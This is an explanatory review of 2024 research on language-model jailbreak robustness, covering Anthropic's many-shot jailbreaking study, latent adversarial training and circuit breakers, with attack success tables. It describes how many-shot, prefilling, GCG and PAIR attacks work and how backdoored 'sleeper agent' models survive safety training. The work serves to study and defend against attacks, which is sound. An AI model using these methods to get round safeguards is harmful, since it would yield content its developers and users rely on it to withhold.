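# Jailbreak robustness research discussed on the Alignment Forum, April to June 2024

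## Many-shot jailbreaking and why fine-tuning did not stop it

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A chat model first learns from a very large body of text. Its developers then teach it to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from sample conversations in which an assistant helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a scoring system rewards the acceptable ones. Neither step reliably removes what the model already knows, so a jailbreak can still recover it.

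Researchers compare defences by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that a model complies with under a given attack. A lower rate is safer, but it depends on the attack as well as the model. A defence that holds against last year's attacks may fail against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. What the attacker can see also matters. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and internal activations, as can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whereas customers of a closed service see only text.

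The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The model may still be vulnerable to attacks they didn't include. Some researchers therefore shifted their focus from the model's text to its representations, the patterns of activations inside it at a given layer.

### The Alignment Forum and the events of 2024

Much of the argument over these ideas took place on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human values. Habryka (2018) introduced it in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* as a hub for technical work, built by the team behind the discussion site LessWrong. The two sites share a database but keep separate vote totals. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, every post or comment on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, and Forum members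 can promote LessWrong posts to the Forum. In 2021, some 50 to 100 people could post on the Forum without review. Everyone else had to submit work for approval or post on LessWrong and hope that a member would promote it.

The disputed work appeared between March and July 2024. A paper in March described latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a model's hidden layers during training rather than its input. Anthropic published its study of many-shot jailbreaking on 2 April. In June, Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers, a family of methods that disrupt the representations behind harmful output. The code for circuit breakers was released in July, the same month as outside tests of the method and a paper on a targeted form of LAT.

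### How the attack works

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) describes an attack that exploits long context windows. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and in commercial models it grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to as many as ten million. The attack gives the model a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then puts the real request at the end. Each question with its answer is one "shot". A safety-trained model still refuses after a handful of shots but often complies after a few hundred.

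Anil and colleagues favour in-context learning as the explanation. This is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word. On this account, a long record of an assistant complying with every request works the same way, as a set of examples of compliance.

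"Many-shot Jailbreaking" tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. The test sets included requests for help with malicious projects, yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy, and openings for the model to insult the user. On the personality questions, about 128 shots were enough to make all five models give the harmful answers. On Claude 2.0, which was used for most of the experiments, five shots did not work on the malicious requests, while 256 worked consistently. The harmful response rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. The examples did not have to match the topic of the final request as long as they were varied, so an attacker may not need to have dangerous material already to extract more of it.

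Two further results made it less likely that the finding was specific to one training recipe. Performance on tasks unrelated to safety, such as trivia, logic and common-sense questions, improved with added examples along the same kind of curve. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models also tended to need fewer examples for the attack to reach a given chance of success, which would make sense if the attack relies on in-context learning, since larger models are often better at it. Anil and colleagues hypothesised that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share the same mechanisms. They showed that two simplified mechanisms of in-context learning produce power laws of this shape, but left to future work the question of whether real models use them. If the hypothesis is right, a defence that blocks the attack may also damage in-context learning that users want.

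### The power law

The curve has a simple formula. For an attack with n examples,

−E[log P(harmful response | n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, averaged over many requests. It falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely, so a defender wants it high. C sets the curve's starting height, which represents the model's resistance when there are few examples. The exponent α sets how fast that resistance falls as examples are added. However large n grows, the left side never drops below K, so the typical probability of a harmful answer never rises above e^(−K). When K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and slope −α. An advantage of this measure over a count of successful jailbreaks is that it can detect a change while the chance of success is still tiny.

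An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction between C and α matters. Suppose K = 0, α = 0.5 and C = 8, and one kind of fine-tuning doubles C while another cuts α to 0.1.

| Examples in the prompt | Before fine-tuning (C = 8, α = 0.5) | C doubled (C = 16, α = 0.5) | Slope flattened (C = 8, α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
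| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1% |

Doubling C lowers the probability of a harmful answer at four examples from 2% to 0.03%. But the third column is just the second column moved down a row, so an attacker can get the same result with four times as many examples, and a long enough context window can fit them. If the slope is flattened instead, as in the last column, an attacker would need about a billion examples to reach 37%.

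### What Anthropic tried

A shorter context window would end the attack and would also take away the benefits of long inputs, so Anil and colleagues looked for something better. They first asked whether more of the usual safety training would do, and followed the curve as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning progressed. The intercept rose. The slope did not flatten. (One caption in the paper has the intercept falling, apparently a slip, since the text describes a rise.)

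Next they trained against the attack itself. They fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, then tested it on prompts with up to 30. The model became less likely to give a harmful answer to a bare request, but the exponent barely changed. Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. They used a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts in its training mix with many-shot attacks, so that the model produced harmful answers and a preference model penalised them. Increasing the attacks to as much as half of the mix made no qualitative difference. K, the other quantity that could have provided a lasting defence, did not change significantly either.

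Training can sometimes flatten such a curve. When Anil and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models examples of *harmless* answers, the slope for harmless answers went to zero, because the models already gave those answers without the examples. The models could still learn the harmful pattern from context as easily as before.

Each unit added to the intercept multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs, and Anil and colleagues allowed that this might be enough to protect a deployed model with a fixed context window. They doubted that the protection would last, because they had also found that adding a second, unrelated jailbreak to the many-shot prompt could lower the intercept and shorten the prompt required. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the post that accompanied the paper, concluded that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". It also reported that context windows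 had grown from 4,000 to a million tokens in little more than a year, a factor of 250. With the invented α of 0.5, that growth alone would cancel a sixteenfold increase in C.

Changing the prompt worked better than fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues tested two prompt changes on requests involving deception, using an attack of about 200 examples that succeeded 61% of the time against the undefended model. Adding demonstrations of refusal before the incoming text reduced the success rate to 54%, and adding written warnings before and after the text reduced it to 2%.

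This last defence modifies the prompt after the attacker has written it, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights in advance and the attacker can always respond by supplying more context. A provider can add this step without retraining the model, but it protects only a service whose operator controls the input, not a model whose weights have been downloaded. The 2% figure also doesn't show how well the warning would work against an adaptive attack. Anil and colleagues called for tests of how the defence affects the model's usefulness, and Anthropic named variations that might evade detection as a continuing concern. By the time it published, the company had put some mitigations in place and briefed other developers. It published partly because it thought others would soon discover such a simple attack themselves.

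### Later attempts to flatten the slope

A year later, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), which shares an author with the original paper, reported a more hopeful result. It combined fine-tuning with input sanitization, in which the host strips out the special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. An attacker who wants to fake a dialogue must then invent substitute markers. Anil and colleagues had found that altered markers changed the intercept but not the slope. The new paper's training data, about 4,000 items in all, included examples with invented markers, ordinary conversations, and a small number of number-sequence puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning.

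On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, the slope disappeared on three of the four test sets and shrank on the fourth. Under the longest attacks that would reliably fit, two AI judges rated only 3% to 4% of the original model's answers on the insults test appropriate, compared with 97% to 100% after fine-tuning. On one set of harmful questions, the figure rose from about 55% to 98%. The drawbacks were small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests and could still learn a new task from examples, but the judges preferred the original model's style in long ordinary conversations.

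Ackerman and Panickssery attributed the flatter slope to the invented markers in their training data. They also conceded that a small model may resist some attacks simply because it cannot parse unfamiliar markers, which would make the sanitization step look more effective than it is. The two experiments also differ in the length of the attacks, which may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, so their model had to resist attacks up to three times as long as any in its training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of up to 49 examples on harmful questions and 65 on insults, but tested on no more than 48, so their model never faced an attack longer than its training had covered. They also kept all their prompts within 8,192 tokens. For the test set where some slope remained, they projected that jailbreaks would return at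 around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times their limit but well within the model's window of about 128,000 tokens. Their result shows that fine-tuning can flatten the curve over the range it covers, but leaves open whether the curve stays flat beyond it.

They also tried adding vectors to the model's activations, meant to help it tell its own words from the user's. Every version was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also disrupted the model's normal use of context. They tested only one small model and one kind of intervention, but the result shows the trade-off that Anil and colleagues had feared.

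In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what the attack does to those activations. They put increasing numbers of harmful examples before a fixed harmful question and recorded the model's representation each time. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the representation moved step by step from the region where harmful requests normally fall towards the region of harmless ones, and it had crossed over by 16 examples. Chen and colleagues interpret this as temporary fine-tuning. To a first approximation, N harmful examples in the prompt shift the representation in the same direction as N training steps on those examples would. If that is right, a customer of a closed service can use a long prompt to do something like training refusals away for a single query, as anyone with the weights can already do through actual training.

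Chen and colleagues' defence adds a single fixed example of a refusal after the user's request. Against many-shot attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it cut the success rate from 63.5% to 4.2% on the Llama model and from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen. The same example was much less effective earlier in the prompt, leaving the Llama rate at 58% when placed at the start and 42.5% in the middle. This fits the earlier Anthropic result, where refusals placed in front helped little and warnings placed at both ends helped a great deal. Their explanation that the added refusal pulls the representation of the request back to safety fits less well, because models of this type read from left to right, and text that comes after a request cannot change how the model has already represented it. The refusal must act on what the model computes next. The attacks in their main comparison also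 predate the defence, so the low rates do not show how well it would work against an attacker who expects it.

Their undefended baselines give some idea of how well the attack worked by 2026. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with about 10% of the HarmBench requests under many-shot attack, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 examples. These rates are far below those on the two small open models, although they still rose as the prompts grew longer. Anthropic had meanwhile moved its main defence outside the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies separate classifiers that screen the exchange between user and model as the primary safeguard in production.

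## The case for latent adversarial training

Anthropic trained its models against an attack that its researchers had already found. Attacks that nobody has found yet are a harder problem, because a language model accepts far more inputs than any developer can search. Supporters of latent adversarial training (LAT) expect many failures to be easier to trigger by disturbing the model's activations than by searching for prompts. Whatever its wording, a jailbreak has to work through the model's internal representations, which are more compact and abstract than the texts that produce them. Training a model to behave well under such disturbances may also fix failures for which nobody has an example input.

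### Where the idea came from

Researchers in image recognition had used LAT since at least 2018 to make classifiers robust to small distortions with little computation. The argument about undiscovered failures developed separately. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) thank Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for earlier posts about it.

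Christiano's *Worst-case guarantees* (2019) considered systems that perform well on average but could fail catastrophically on a rare input. One proposal was to train an adversary to find such inputs and penalise the model for what it does on them. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) developed this proposal and explained where it fails. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to write the input that triggers the bad behaviour. Somebody might publish the factors after the model's release, and the model would then misbehave. A simpler trigger could be a date later than anything in the training data.

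Christiano's remedy was to relax the adversary's task, so that it only has to describe a bad input rather than produce one. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. One example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The adversary must be able to find a bad pseudo-input easily if one exists, and a good model must still be able to pass. These requirements are in tension. If the adversary could submit "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", its task would be easy, but no model would pass.

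In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) turned this into a procedure for neural networks. An "Agent" processes an input, and a "Surgeon" alters some of its activations to make its output as bad as possible. Training then updates the Agent to do well despite the alterations. With the RSA-2048 model, the Surgeon doesn't need to find the factors, because it can directly flip the internal switch that they would flip. Jermyn compared the alterations to intrusive thoughts, which the Agent must learn not to act on.

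Here too the adversary can have too much freedom. A Surgeon that could rewrite the activations just before the output could force the model to produce any word. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping it away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. The opposite danger was that the Agent's calculations might be so scrambled that no permitted change would produce the bad behaviour. Jermyn thought this unlikely unless the model was trying to deceive its developers, and LAT would come too late for a model that had already learned to deceive.

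In a comment on the post, Jozdien asked why the training wouldn't push the Agent towards scrambled internals. Casper replied that a model could actively scramble them only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them. That addresses deliberate concealment, but a milder worry remains, because the training signal is the same whether the bad behaviour has gone or the adversary has merely stopped finding it.

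### The objective and one training step

To write the method down, split the model into two parts. The lower layers, f, turn an input x into a latent state, and the upper layers, g, turn that state into an output. A loss function L measures how far the output is from the desired answer y. In Casper and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, the two kinds of training are:

Ordinary: min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

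Latent: min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the model's weights, δᵢ is the perturbation applied to example i, and ε is the maximum size of the adversary's perturbation. The inner "max" finds the most damaging perturbation, and the outer "min" adjusts the weights to withstand it. The formulas differ only in where δᵢ enters. Perturbing activations has a practical advantage for language models, because an adversary can nudge activations slightly in the direction that raises the loss but cannot do this with text, which comes in separate tokens.

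A training step begins with an example input and the answer the developers want. The lower layers process the input, and the adversary adds a perturbation to the resulting activations. It computes which direction would raise the loss, moves the perturbation that way, and shrinks it if it exceeds ε. After several rounds, the training algorithm holds the perturbation fixed and updates the weights so that the model gives the desired answer despite it. The next step starts with a new perturbation, aimed at the updated model. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to their range in the current batch of examples, to keep the model out of irrelevant states.

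A hidden unit might stay near zero on every prompt the developers have tried, but turn off refusals when its activation rises above 1. Ordinary training provides no signal to correct this, because no training prompt activates the unit. A latent adversary can raise the activation directly. The loss then jumps, and the resulting update weakens the unit's influence on the answer, even though nobody knows which prompt would have activated it.

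Casper and colleagues use perturbed activations to stand in for unknown inputs that the model may meet after release. They say explicitly that they are not defending against an attacker who can alter activations. Some perturbed states correspond to no possible input, so part of the training may go towards preventing failures that could never happen. An unfamiliar prompt may also shift the representation further than ε allows. For example, the training perturbations may not cover a shift as large as the one Chen and colleagues later found under many-shot prompts.

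### The experiments of March 2024

Casper and colleagues planted trojans in their models to imitate failures that developers have missed. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean data with ordinary adversarial training, LAT, or random perturbations of the same size as LAT's. They tested the models on ordinary data, on the trojans, and on attacks or undesirable text that the clean training had not included.

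Improving robustness often reduces ordinary performance, so the researchers compared the methods by their Pareto frontiers, the best trade-offs each achieved between the two. A larger area under the frontier is better. The percentages below show how much more LAT improved that area than ordinary adversarial training did.

| Task and model | Held-out attacks or undesirable text | Trojans |
|---|---|---|
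| Image classification (ResNet-50 on ImageNet) | LAT better by 68% | LAT better by 68% for patch triggers, 1.5% for natural features |
| Text classification (DeBERTa-v3-large) | LAT better by 1.1% | LAT better by 1.0% |
| Text generation (Llama-2-7B-chat, Anthropic data) | Little to separate the methods | LAT better |
| Text generation (Llama-2-7B-chat, BeaverTails data) | LAT better | Ordinary adversarial training better |

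The image results are the strongest. The models were tested on 18 kinds of attack that were not used in training, and every point on the frontiers came from LAT. Ordinary adversarial training made most models less robust to these attacks, which supports the claim that training on known attacks can make a model more vulnerable to others.

In text classification, where the models had to recognise descriptions of people being injured, LAT's advantage was only about 1%. The language experiments also don't show how LAT compares with training on attacks written as text. Their "ordinary" adversarial training perturbed the word embeddings, the vectors into which a model first converts its tokens. These are already an internal state, and LAT perturbed activations only a few layers deeper.

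For text generation, Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to produce undesirable text and eight trojans, which are nonsense phrases each triggered by a keyword. They then measured how well further training on desirable text made the model forget both. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, LAT was better at removing the harmful text but worse at removing the trojans. On the Anthropic data, LAT was better at removing the same eight trojans, and Casper and colleagues don't explain the reversal. In some runs, all three methods made the model more likely to produce a planted phrase. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have no direct way to tell whether training had weakened or strengthened a trojan.

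Casper and colleagues tried latent adversarial training (LAT) at different layers and chose one that gave good ordinary and robust performance. A developer worried about an unknown failure has no robustness score for that failure to guide the choice. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that LAT was sensitive to the choice of layer, less predictable than ordinary adversarial training, and harder to configure. They tested no jailbreaks and no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

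### Giving the adversary a target

The March adversary tried only to steer the model away from the desired answer, which it could do by making the model produce nonsense. In July, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific goal. Each training example now consisted of a harmful request, a refusal c and a harmful answer r:

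Adversary minimises: −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

Model minimises: −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r)) + a penalty for losing ordinary abilities

P(r) and P(c) are the probabilities of the two answers under the perturbation. The adversary tries to make the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely, and the model learns to do the reverse. The penalty applies to harmless requests without a perturbation. In the Llama-3 experiments, it grew as the model's predictions on those requests moved away from the original model's. The adversary could perturb four layers spread through the network, but only at the positions of the request.

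Targeted LAT gives up part of the original aim, because developers must know what bad output looks like, though still not which prompt will produce it. That is reasonable for jailbreaks, since it is easier to list the things a model should not help with than all the ways of asking for them. Untargeted LAT did less harm to general performance than targeted LAT. It was comparable or slightly worse against most of the six attacks, but much worse against two.

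Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted LAT to refusal training and to adversarial training on word embeddings. The attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-instruct were:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker starts the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
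| AutoPrompt (automated search for text) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG (automated search for a suffix) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The combination did as well as or better than refusal training against every attack, but the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from LAT because it has no column for the other two methods without LAT. The experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat included that comparison. Refusal training with embedding perturbations had already reduced every attack's success rate to 4.3% or less, from as much as 27.7% on the original model. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness, but there was little room for improvement.

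The rates also depend heavily on the grader. The AI grader used for the table put PAIR's success against the original Llama-3 model at 8.9%, while a second grader put it at 54%. The overall ranking of the defences was similar under both, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating risk. For many-shot attacks, the table gives a single rate of 0% rather than rates at different prompt lengths, so it doesn't show whether LAT flattened the slope that Anthropic's fine-tuning had left unchanged. Sheshadri and colleagues found the LAT-trained Llama-3 model relatively hard to jailbreak by hand but still succeeded, in one case by presenting the request as a question about history.

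The measured side effects were small. Llama-3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. Llama-2 had a larger drop on MT-Bench, which rates conversational answers, from 0.633 to 0.586.

A large part of the case for LAT is that it needs less compute. The main comparison was with R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence), a form of adversarial training. R2D2 uses GCG to search for adversarial suffixes, strings of text added to a request, and trains the model to refuse despite them. Each search takes many passes through the model. On Llama-2 trained with R2D2, 0.7% of GCG attacks succeeded, the kind R2D2 trains against, but so did 6.5% of PAIR attacks and 7.3% of prefilling attacks. The combination with LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one of the measures of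 robustness and general performance. It used over 700 times fewer passes, although that count ignores how many can run in parallel, and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Every training run except R2D2's fitted on a single GPU, and all finished in under 12 hours.

### Backdoors and forgotten knowledge

Targeted LAT did better on backdoors than the March version had. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with backdoors that made them answer harmfully when a trigger appeared, and trained them without using the triggers. They scored the answers with a reward model, on which safer answers score higher. On one model, the average score with the trigger present was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and 2.7 when that training included LAT. They suggested that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Hubinger and others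 had shown that such backdoors could survive safety training. The evidence is narrower than the suggestion, because all five backdoors produced harmful answers of a familiar kind. This gave the adversary a suitable target, which it would lack if the developers had not imagined the hidden behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to help a model forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then tried to bring the knowledge back by training repeatedly on just two examples. This retraining closed 59.9% of the gap in test scores between the treated and original models when LAT had been used, compared with 74.7% when it had not. They had hypothesised that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour, and they wrote that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this. The relearning test suggests that much of the knowledge remained in the model and could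 be recovered by anyone able to fine-tune the weights.

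## The case for circuit breakers

The circuit-breaker method trains a model to disrupt its own activations whenever it starts on a harmful answer. Its training involves no adversary, unlike latent adversarial training (LAT), which teaches a model to keep giving the right answer while an adversary disturbs its activations. Researchers at the startup Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published the method on 6 June 2024 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Short Circuiting* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Three of the researchers had helped to devise the suffix attack GCG in 2023.

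### Why target internal states

Refusal training acts mainly at the start of an answer, where the model either declines or begins to comply. In an October talk, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou (2024) described the harmful states beyond that point as "very well connected", so a model that begins to comply usually continues to the end. Llama-3-8B complied with 12.4% of plain harmful requests, but with 84.9% when the attacker wrote the start of the answer for it, a technique called prefilling.

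Adversarial training blocks the routes into those states one at a time, and there are endless routes. But whichever route an attacker takes, the model still has to compute the harmful answer, and it does so over many steps. Zou and colleagues therefore distinguish a vulnerability, which is a particular way of triggering harmful output, from a hazard, which is the model's ability to produce that output at all, and they aim to remove the hazard. As with targeted LAT, developers would need examples of the harmful output but not of the prompts that might produce it.

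The argument rests on the premise that the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on the attack that elicited it. This is an empirical claim and may be only partly true. Chen and colleagues later found that many-shot prompts move the representation of a harmful *request* into the region of harmless ones. If an attack can do the same to the representation of the *answer*, a circuit breaker may not trigger.

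### Representation rerouting, step by step

The main circuit breaker method is representation rerouting (RR), which needs two sets of text. For the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They discarded any that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, which they planned to use for testing. The retain set contains text on which the model should not change. It included ordinary instructional conversations and XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

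Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests. Text that begins with such a request may put the model into a refusing state, and training would then disrupt that state instead of the one that produces harmful answers. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests and kept only the harmful answers, which lowered the average success rate across six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to Llama-3's retain set to preserve its tendency to refuse. Leaving those refusals out lowered the attack success rate further, to 0.6%, but made the model worse at ordinary conversation.

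Training uses two copies of the model. One is the frozen original, which serves as a reference. The other has low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to its layers, and training changes only these. Both copies read the same text, and the algorithm compares their representations at chosen layers (10 and 20 in the language experiments). Write h for the original's representation and h′ for the trained copy's. The losses are:

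Rerouting loss, on the circuit breaker set: L_s = ReLU(cos(h, h′))

Retain loss, on the retain set: L_r = ‖h − h′‖₂

Total: L = c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 when they are aligned, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A cosine of 0.8 on a harmful example therefore adds 0.8 to the loss, while a cosine of 0 or −0.3 adds nothing. Training pushes the harmful representation away from its original direction only until the two are at right angles. The retain loss is the straight-line distance between the two representations, so any movement on harmless text increases it.

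The weights c_s and c_r change as training goes on. At step t of T,

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α·t/2T

The rerouting weight starts at α and the retain weight at 0, and both end at α/2. (The pseudocode in the paper's first version swaps the two, but an appendix describes the order given here.) Starting the retain weight at zero does little harm, since the adapters have barely changed the model by then. Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3 for 150 steps with α = 10, so halfway through, the rerouting weight is 7.5 and the retain weight is 2.5. If the cosine on a harmful example is still 0.8 and the copy has drifted by 0.4 on a harmless one, the total loss is 7.5 × 0.8 + 2.5 × 0.4 = 7, of which rerouting contributes 6. At the end, when both weights are 5, the same values would give a loss of 4 + 2 = 6, a third of it from drift.

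The rerouting loss pushes the harmful representation away from its original position without specifying where it should go. In practice the model often begins a harmful answer and then lapses into meaningless text. RMU, an earlier method for making models forget hazardous knowledge, instead pushes the representation towards one fixed random direction. That version failed to train on Llama-3. On Mistral-7B it had a lower average attack success rate than RR (2.8% against 7.0%), but also a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5).

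Zou and colleagues also checked that the method worked as intended inside the model. They supplied the opening of a harmful answer and tracked the cosine similarity between the two copies' internal representations at each token. From layer 10 onwards, it changed sharply while the model was still processing the supplied text. When they disguised the key word in the same opening, the change in Mistral came only after the model had started generating text. The mechanism still worked, but an attacker who can delay it further may get some useful content first.

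The whole procedure took 20 minutes on a single GPU.

### Results on HarmBench

Zou and colleagues tested RR on two open-weight models, scored the responses with HarmBench's AI grader, and checked the scores by hand. They included a Mistral model trained with R2D2 for comparison. They also introduced Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

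| Attack | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral + RR | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3 + RR | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN (automated search for readable prompts) | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T (prompts developed on another model) | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
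| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Translation into six languages | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Prefilling of the answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Optimised input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Altered activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
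| Average of all ten rows | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

RR cut the average attack success rate by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama-3. The prefilling results are the best evidence for the theory. Prefilling bypasses the model's decision to refuse, so refusal training fails, but RR acts on the answer itself and cuts the success rate on Llama-3 from 84.9% to 3.3%. The last two attacks in the list also matter because they require access to the model's internals and can do things that no written prompt can.

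R2D2, which was trained against GCG, did better than RR against that attack and against translated requests. It was much weaker against the other attacks, and more than half of PAIR and TAP-T attacks succeeded. Its MT-Bench score was also lower, at 6.00 compared with 7.53 for Mistral with RR and 7.60 for the original Mistral. Adversarial training may not explain the whole gap, since R2D2 had received only supervised fine-tuning and did not start from the same chat model.

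RR's weakest results on Mistral were against PAIR and TAP-T, which reword the request in fluent language, possibly because a reworded request leads to an answer unlike those in the circuit breaker set. The attacks were "unseen" in that none appeared in training, but Zou and colleagues used ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set to help choose the training settings. None of the attacks in the table was designed to defeat rerouting.

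Cygnet scored higher than the original Llama-3 on MT-Bench (8.21 against 8.05) and resisted every attack tested except optimised embeddings. Zou and colleagues describe the reduction in harmful output as roughly two orders of magnitude, though the averages differ by a factor of 48. It is unclear how much of this is due to circuit breakers, because Zou said in the October talk only that Cygnet "had some other techniques as well". The result for plain RR is therefore the better guide to what rerouting can do.

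### Images, agents and kinds of harm

Attackers can also steer a vision-language model's answer by making tiny changes to an image's pixels, a method that has worked against image classifiers for a decade. Zou and colleagues added RR to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B and tested it on 133 harmful pairs of image and text, with each image optimised against the model under attack. Compliance fell from 91.0% to 14.3%. A written safety instruction held compliance to 12.0% when the images were unaltered, but it did not help under attack, when compliance was 96.2%. With RR, the model's scores on two tests of ordinary image understanding stayed within half a point of the original's.

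Agents can do harm through actions, such as sending a fraudulent email. The researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions that Llama-3 could carry out by calling software functions. RR reduced compliance from 58% to 8% on plain requests. Some commercial services also let users force the model to begin its reply with a function call, which is similar to prefilling. When the attacker did this, RR reduced compliance from 82% to 14%. The model's score on a standard test of function calling rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

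Both extensions needed new training data, with harmful examples involving images in one case and function calls in the other. An experiment on categories of harm suggests why. Zou and colleagues divided the training data into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 on each and tested every model on all six. Each model was well protected in the category it was trained on. Its protection in other categories depended on how similar they were to that one, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. The choice of category mattered less on Mistral. The method may therefore generalise well to new attacks but still protect poorly against kinds of harm that developers did not anticipate, a limit it shares with targeted LAT.

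Zou and colleagues stated two further limits. They focused on single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer. The method also applies only to content that a model should never produce. It would not help a vision-language model used to label pictures, for example, because a wrong label is not harmful in itself. Within those limits, they claimed to have moved away from the "cat-and-mouse" contest between attacks and patches. The Center for AI Safety called the results encouraging in its newsletter but warned that no single approach was likely to be a perfect, permanent solution.

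### The cost in refused requests

According to the abstract, the method prevents harmful output "without sacrificing utility". On the usual benchmarks this is close to true. Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3. The largest drop on any of the six was just under two points, on a test of common sense. But these benchmarks contain few requests that an overcautious model would refuse, so they provide little evidence about over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

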